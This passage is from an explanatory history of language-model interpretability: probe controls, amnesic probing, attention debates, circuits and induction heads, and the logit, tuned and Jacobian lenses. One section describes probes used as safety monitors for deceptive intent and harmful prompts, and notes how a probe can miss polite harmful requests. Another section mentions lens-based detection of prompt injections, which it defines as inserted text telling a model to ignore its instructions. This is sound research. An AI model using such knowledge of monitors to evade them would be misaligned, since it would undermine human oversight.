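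On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, which lowered selectivity to 4.5 because the larger probe was much better at memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not improve selectivity for parts of speech.

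The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected that this control task gives a word the same tag every time, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor comparison for real language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to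 transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that succeeds by memorising then gets a worse score without a separate control task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) revealed a further problem with the random-tag control when it tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The control assumes that activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels, but they do contain the word's identity, which alone determines the label.

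Researchers still use control tasks and now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

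### Removing what the probe finds

Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show that a model uses the property the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by erasing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same kind of subtraction to remove a single direction from word vectors.

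Removing directions damages activations whatever they encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and before any removal it was right 94% of the time. These are the results for its last layer, which has 768 dimensions:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
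| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is the most convincing. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer. A probe identified phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. The model's predictions therefore don't depend on it, even though the last layer contains it. The dependency result is much weaker than the drop of 87 points suggests, because removing 738 random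 directions out of 768 lowered accuracy almost as much.

BERT's errors help to explain what it uses part-of-speech information for. In a second experiment, with the word to be predicted masked, removing this information reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

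Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across six properties between how accurately a probe predicted a property and how much removing that property harmed the model's performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can predict accurately. The method also removes only the information that a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after it was removed from an earlier layer.

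### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights seemed easier to use than probes because they are part of the model's computation and need no extra classifier. Many papers displayed them as heat maps over the input and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for a prediction. By 2019 this practice had also led to a dispute, focused on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, over whether the weights caused predictions or only correlated with them.

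In such a network, the probability that a film review is positive is

*ŷ* = σ(*θ* · Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub> *h*<sub>t</sub>)

where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the network's state at word *t*, the attention weights α<sub>t</sub> sum to one, and *θ* is a learned vector. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when they deleted it. On IMDB reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37. In a simpler network that processed each word without its context, it was about 0.65.

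They then kept the states *h*<sub>t</sub> fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. An optimiser could also find weights very different from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, most of the weight was originally on "waste", but the output was still 0.01 when most of it was on "was". Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words determine the diagnosis.

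This can happen because each state of a recurrent network can contain information from the whole review. If *θ* · *h*<sub>t</sub> is −4.6 at every word, the formula gives an output of σ(−4.6) ≈ 0.01 whatever the weights are. A large weight on "waste" applies to the state at that position, which may depend as much on the surrounding words as on "waste" itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. On the diabetes task, it varied considerably with the random seed alone.

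Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks that gave every word equal attention weight. On two news tasks, this hardly lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Altering the weights on such tasks proves little, because the network does not need attention to do them. On a diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

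For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. It matched them, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then used each network's weights to guide a simple classifier that processes each word without context. On IMDB, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though the network could have reached the same predictions with different weights.

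The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist and warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation. They defend it as a plausible explanation, which can be useful to people without exactly matching the network's reasoning. Akula and Zhu (2022) tested part of that defence with human participants in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They concluded that attention maps were not suitable for increasing people's trust in a model or reliance on it, even on tasks where attention agreed well with gradients. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate would not be settled soon.

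Transformers make attention heat maps harder to interpret because they have many heads in many layers. By the later layers, the residual stream at the position a head attends to already includes information from earlier tokens. An attention weight also doesn't show what information the head moves or whether later layers use it.

### Probes as monitors

Probes are still used despite these disputes, partly because they can detect information even if the model itself doesn't use it, though such information wouldn't explain the model's behavior. Since 2023, researchers have adapted probes into safety monitors, which check a model's activations for warning signs while it runs. Google has worked on such monitors for its own commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews earlier probes that detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often sooner and more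 efficiently than classifiers that read the text. Probes need less computation because they reuse activations the model already computes, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole text again.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared probes with much larger language models at recognising harmful prompts. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small commercial model with an estimated 8 billion parameters, scored 83.2. A probe with 1.4 million parameters reached 88.2, so most of the performance was available from a single direction. The paper calls these experiments preliminary. The probes were trained on labelled examples, while the language models were given only an instruction, and much stronger models have appeared since.

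A probe can still score well without detecting the property it is meant to detect, which is the problem that motivated control tasks. If harmful prompts in the training data tend to be longer or blunter than harmless ones, a probe may learn length or bluntness instead, and it will then miss a short, polite harmful request. Researchers now also use probes as the baseline for judging sparse autoencoders.

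## Circuits and the split into two research communities, 2020–2022

Probes and attention maps describe a network's activations, but not how the weights produce them. In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to read that computation directly from the weights, and a team at OpenAI extended the work. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, so this line of research began outside language processing.

### The Distill Circuits thread

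From March 2020, the team published its results in *Distill*, an online journal, as a series called the Circuits thread. In *Thread* (2020), Cammarata, Carter and colleagues presented the series as a living document that could gain authors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the series with *Zoom In* (2020), which made three claims they called speculative: that networks consist of meaningful directions, many of which are single neurons; that the weights between these directions form circuits that carry out recognisable computations; and that similar directions and circuits form in different networks.

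Their best-studied example was a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A simpler curve detector in an earlier layer feeds into each of these neurons through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. To test this account, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This result is harder to get by accident than high probe accuracy, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not produce working curve detectors.

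"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) acknowledged that its rigorous claims about circuits covered much less than claims about a whole model would. Its evidence that different networks form the same circuits was anecdotal. Some neurons were also hard to analyse because they responded to unrelated things, such as one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them could stand for 25 different connections.

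*Zoom In* mentions the "mechanistic implementations" of neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and trace its first public use to the Circuits thread. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. Saliency maps were then the dominant way to explain image classifiers, but several papers had cast doubt on them. Olah recalled in 2024 that a senior colleague at Google Brain had dismissed all interpretability research because of them. He hoped a new term would persuade such sceptics to reconsider. He was therefore contrasting his work with a method from computer vision, not with the probing of language models.

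### Two heads that continue a pattern

Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a second series, this time on language models. In its first paper, Elhage and colleagues compared their goal to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They began with transformers that have one or two attention layers and no MLPs. In a two-layer model they found a circuit that continues "A B … A" with "B".

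Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some words later, "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. In layer 1, a head at "Dursley" attends to the previous token and adds information about "Mrs" to the residual stream at "Dursley".
2. In layer 2, a second head computes its query at the new "Mrs" from that word. It computes its key at "Dursley" from what the first head added there, which also represents "Mrs". The query and key match, so the second head attends to "Dursley".
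3. The value at "Dursley" represents "Dursley" itself. The second head adds it to the stream at the new "Mrs", which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next word.

If the match gives "Dursley" a score of 6 and nine other tokens score 0, softmax puts about 98% of the attention on "Dursley". When there is no match, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. The circuit needs two layers because, in a one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it.

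The circuit also clarifies the dispute over whether attention explains a model's behavior. A heat map of the induction head would correctly highlight "Dursley", but it would not show that the head attends there because "Mrs" comes before it.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others does not help predict such text, yet the heads still attended to the predicted positions. The researchers also checked the weights by multiplying the matrices along the path from an attended token to the logits. If a head copies tokens, most of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues should be positive. This was true of all the induction heads, both for copying and for the matching in step 2. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it receives.

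A later correction fixed a software bug in the measurements of how heads connect. The corrected results still showed the main connection, but two of the induction heads also depended on a head that attends to several preceding tokens. GPT-2 may produce the same behaviour in another way. An earlier head seems to copy the position of the previous "Mrs" to the new one, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. Finding the behaviour in a new model is therefore not enough to identify the circuit behind it.

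### The evidence on in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The term more commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, but they used it for the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more context. They measured this improvement by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token.

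Reading the weights was too difficult in models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They studied 34 models throughout training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 (in natural-log units) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A value of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at a later position in the text as at an earlier one. Induction heads formed during the same period, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. This is a correlation, and other mechanisms could have formed at the same time.

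To test for a causal link, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with that of the token before it:

*k*′<sub>j</sub> = σ(α) *k*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ(α)) *k*<sub>j−1</sub>

Training sets α separately for each head. The change makes the first head unnecessary, so even a single layer can match on the preceding token. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

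The most direct evidence came from removing one head at a time from trained models, over 50,000 times. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning, probably because it made ordinary predictions worse and so left more for the context to improve. A high score on this measure is therefore not always a sign of a better model.

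Olsson and colleagues did not run these removals on their larger models. The cost of a full set grows faster than model size, so a model ten times as large costs about 21 times as much to test. They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Larger models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
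| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The small models had one to six layers, and the larger ones had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. In the largest, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a text. Another, given lines such as "January bird", attended to earlier lines that also paired a month with an animal, such as "April fish", rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. It put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions across similar problems. These examples make the hypothesis plausible for large models, but they cannot establish that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Larger models have more heads, and other combinations of heads may form in the same window of training and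 contribute more.

Quanta Magazine (2022) was less cautious, reporting that induction heads appeared to contribute strongly to remarkable abilities of the most complex models, including arithmetic.

### Two communities

By then, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing neural language models for years. They had produced much of the work on probes and attention, and many were interested in linguistics. In November 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which soon became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The association's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

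The newer community developed largely outside these institutions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its members often came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. Many worried that language models could threaten humanity's existence and hoped that understanding the models more deeply would reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became an important way to join the community.

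Until mid-2023, these researchers shared most of their work on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. The logit lens, for example, first appeared as a LessWrong post. Anthropic published its circuits papers on its own website. Forum readers took an interest in circuits research early on, and one post recommended *Zoom In* as a source of testable claims that a field could build on. Some members of the community opposed publishing at all because they feared the findings would help developers build more dangerous models.

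Researchers employed by AI companies wrote both circuits series. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, also gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders.

### What "mechanistic" came to mean

As the newer community grew, its name, "mechanistic interpretability", took on several meanings, of which Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four. The choice of meaning affects which work by NLP researchers counts as mechanistic. For example, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe read syntax trees from activations without changing them, while the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues removed information and measured the effect on predictions.

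| Meaning | What it covers | Structural probe | Amnesic probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Arguably |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the newer community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

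Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would not meet it, because one would also have to explain how a model recognises that a text repeats itself and how it gets from attending to a token to predicting it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe accuse the newer community of often reinventing existing methods and rediscovering known results. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, one of that community's leading researchers, attributed activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. By 2018, NLP researchers had also published work on sparse, interpretable word vectors, a precedent for sparse autoencoders. Many tutorials covered only literature from 2021 or 2022 onward, so newcomers were unlikely to come across the earlier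 work.

These examples support the charge against particular methods, but they are weaker evidence against the circuits work, which Saphra and Wiegreffe accept was new in computer vision. They add that work on induction heads in language models went beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads by explaining how two heads work together.

Elhage and colleagues had addressed part of the criticism before anyone made it. In their 2021 paper, they credit earlier studies of attention heads, the logit lens and the critics of attention as explanation, and write that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They claim a different goal, which was to explain a computation from end to end rather than to describe attention patterns. This answers the criticism for their own paper, but not for later work that did not credit earlier research.

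Other members of the community describe it differently. Nanda's guide avoided a strict definition and pointed to a distinct culture and "research taste". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, centres his short history of the field on Olah, whom he counts among the first to attempt a truly systematic programme. He adds that his view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer a technical test, which requires an explanation to be falsifiable and to identify causal mechanisms in the model. The test applies regardless of who did the work, so a careful NLP experiment could count as mechanistic, while a forum post that only describes activations could not.

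### From separate venues to shared methods

The separation began to break down in 2023. Self-described mechanistic interpretability papers appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and BlackboxNLP invited researchers from the newer community to join a panel. In 2024 the field held its own workshop at ICML, another major machine-learning conference, and a regional meeting in New England featured speakers from both groups. Many NLP researchers now called their own work mechanistic. But in slides for that year's BlackboxNLP, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the newer community still rarely attended it or the ACL conferences. One obstacle had been ACL's policy of discouraging authors from posting papers online before review, but the association had recently changed it.

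*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profit organisations and universities including Harvard and MIT. It appeared in a peer-reviewed journal for machine learning in general rather than for NLP. By 2026 the two communities' methods had mixed more than their publication venues had. Diera and Scherp's study of word relations that year combined a linguistic database and linear probes from the older tradition with sparse autoencoders from the newer one.

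## The logit lens and its successors, 2020–2026

In August 2020, more than a year before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found a much quicker way to look inside GPT-2. The post *interpreting GPT* applies the model's last step, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, to residual-stream vectors from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

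logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the residual stream after some layer, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding matrix, written with one row per token. The method needs no labels or training.

Take a model whose stream has only two numbers and whose normalisation scales every vector to length 5. Its vocabulary is "is", "are" and "the", with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Suppose that the stream at "cabinet", in "The keys to the cabinet", is (8, 6) after a middle layer, and that the later layers add (1, 6) to it:

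| Layer | Stream | Normalised | "is" | "are" | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| Last | (9, 12) | (3, 4) | 27% | 73% | under 0.1% |

Halfway through, the lens reads "is", and the later layers correct this to "are".

### Guesses that form layer by layer

nostalgebraist tried the lens on part of the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. After them came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. Where the text breaks off at "an aut", early layers continued it to "autoreceptor" and later ones to the correct "autoregressive". After "175", one early guess was "million", and the model settled on a comma, although the text continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice was usually already among the top candidates.

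Although the residual stream starts out as the embeddings of the input tokens, the logit lens reading was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token after a single layer. A second measurement, which readers of the post suggested, softened this result. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

One test prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it as far as "say". GPT-2 predicted a second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. Induction heads continue such repetitions. At the first "plasma", the word had stayed unusually high in the ranking of predictions through the early layers. nostalgebraist guessed that models preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted as a counterexample that the tokens of "GPT" in the abstract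 were just as rare and did not stay as high.

The post gives two reasons why the last layer's dictionary should work in the middle of the network. First, each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates as they are is the easiest thing for it to learn. Second, training usually includes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so weight decay favours revising a guess a little in every layer. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. If a model rotated the stream at each layer, it could still compute the same outputs, but the lens would return gibberish.

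nostalgebraist also cautioned that activations probably contain information that no list of tokens can express. The post includes no interventions either. A reading of "is" in layer 20 tells us what the unembedding makes of that vector, and the layers in between may make something else of it.

### Vocabulary readings of weights and of other languages

The unembedding matrix can also be applied to weights. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output vector by *W*<sub>U</sub> shows which tokens the neuron promotes directly. In the two-number model, a neuron with the output vector (0, 2) promotes "are", whatever the prompt. In 2021 and 2022, Geva and colleagues described MLP layers this way, as writing vocabulary items into the stream. Researchers have since used the same multiplication to label sparse autoencoder features and check steering vectors. Like the sum of direct contributions to a logit, this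 method leaves out any effect through later layers.

Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on non-English text and found English-like readings in the middle layers. The model may work in English and translate at the end, or its middle layers may hold concepts that belong to no particular language. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations because it maps every hidden state to tokens, and the token nearest to a language-neutral concept could well be English.

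### The tuned lens

The logit lens does not work on every model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

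The lens was also biased. Averaged over a dataset, it gave some tokens more probability than the model's final output did, and others less. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model is 75 times as large as the other.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The later layers may add a vector that is not zero on average, such as the (1, 6) in the example, and the logit lens leaves it out. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, partly because a few dimensions take on very large values in some layers and not in others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b* for each layer:

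tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A h* + *b*)

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. If the later layers of the two-number model always add (1, 6), training will give *b* = (1, 6), and the tuned lens will predict "are" from the middle layer. The lens is trained on the model's own output rather than human labels, which avoids a problem with ordinary probes: they can learn a task that the model itself cannot do.

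Training a full set of these maps took less than an hour on eight GPUs. For models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, and with much less bias. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They identified the directions that mattered most to the lens, set each to its average value, and measured how much the predictions of the lens and the model changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information the lens relies on. However, the result concerns directions in general and does not show that a particular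 word in a middle-layer reading is a step towards the answer.

How the readings change across layers can also be informative. Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts whose examples carried wrong labels, and found with the logit lens that answers read from early layers were often better than those from the last. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the end. They also used the readings to detect prompt injections, which are inserted texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Detection was almost perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method that checks whether a middle-layer activation is unusual did equally well on those five and clearly better on a sixth.

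### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is designed to estimate the model's final prediction, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps before it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method looks for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text.

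A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream when one number of the stream at layer ℓ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over every position *t* in them, and over every position *t*′ from *t* onwards:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ]

The average then takes the place of all the later layers:

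Jacobian lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

If the later layers of the two-number model only add (1, 6), a small change in the middle vector reaches the end unaltered. *J* is then the identity matrix, and the lens outputs "is", as the logit lens does. If the later layers instead swap the two coordinates, *J* swaps them too, turning (8, 6) into (6, 8), and the lens correctly outputs "are".

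The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its use of the concept in that prompt. The quality of the lens depends surprisingly little on how much text is used. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough for the lens to beat the two older ones at finding intermediate steps that the model didn't write out.

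| Lens | Map before the unembedding | Origin of the map | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | None | None needed | All layers use the last layer's coordinates |
| Tuned | *A h* + *b* | Training to match the final prediction | What predicts the output is worth reading |
| Jacobian | *J h* | Average of derivatives | The average effect of later layers holds for the prompt at hand |

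The adding network of Geiger and colleagues illustrates the difference between the last two lenses. It computes *a* = *i* + *j*, *b* = *i* + *j* + *k* and *c* = *k*, but its output copies only *b*. A map trained to predict the output could use *a* + *c* instead, because that sum always equals *b*. The output's derivatives with respect to *a*, *b* and *c* are 0, 1 and 0, so a Jacobian identifies *b* alone. The Jacobian lens therefore has a causal basis that the other two lack. However, it averages effects over many texts, so researchers still need an intervention to tell whether a concept matters on a given prompt.

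### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of *W*<sub>U</sub>*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a direction in the stream that belongs to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens reads "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, they exchanged the activation's "spider" and "ant" coordinates. With *V* as the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors, the swap is

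*c* = *V*<sup>†</sup>*h*,  *h*′ = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

where *V*<sup>†</sup> is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two coordinates even if the vectors are not at right angles. An activation with coordinates of 4 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" ends up with 0.5 and 4, and the rest of it stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the "spider" swap doesn't work just because its vector contains a little of "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

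A harder test applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the lens had only weakly detected the original concept.

Swaps are also relevant to the English readings in Llama 2. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English word "big". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The directions that the lens labels in English therefore affect the answer. They may still represent concepts common to all languages, because swapping a shared direction for "big" would have the same effect.

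### The J-space

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so sums of them can produce almost any activation, but only about 25 are clearly active at a typical position. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of about that many J-lens vectors with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most a tenth of the activation's variance.

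This small part has most of the effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues recorded a vector for each concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another along each part, and did the same for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions:

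| Part swapped | New item among the top five answers | Two-step answer changes to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens selects directions for their effect on output words, so the results in the first column are less surprising than they look. The results in the second column are better evidence because the swapped concept is not the word the model produces.

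For a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely fell. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

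Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which one theory from neuroscience says makes information available for report and reasoning by broadcasting it widely across the brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists some ways the comparison fails. For example, a transformer has no feedback loops within one pass through its layers and no cleanly separate specialist parts.

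In one experiment, a model was given a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task was, but the model relied on it for only some tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named and its choice of a famous author in that language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

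### Which lens reads best

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken step in advance. The Jacobian lens found that step most often on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and large on others, such as prompts involving several languages. The tuned lens came last. For one question, the answer was "red" and the unspoken step was "Mars", but the tuned lens gave "red" from early on and never ranked "Mars" first. On two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as erasing those of the other lenses.

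The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The choice of lens therefore depends on whether one wants the model's current guess or an intermediate step towards it. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, because it finds much of the same content as their Jacobian lens in later layers.

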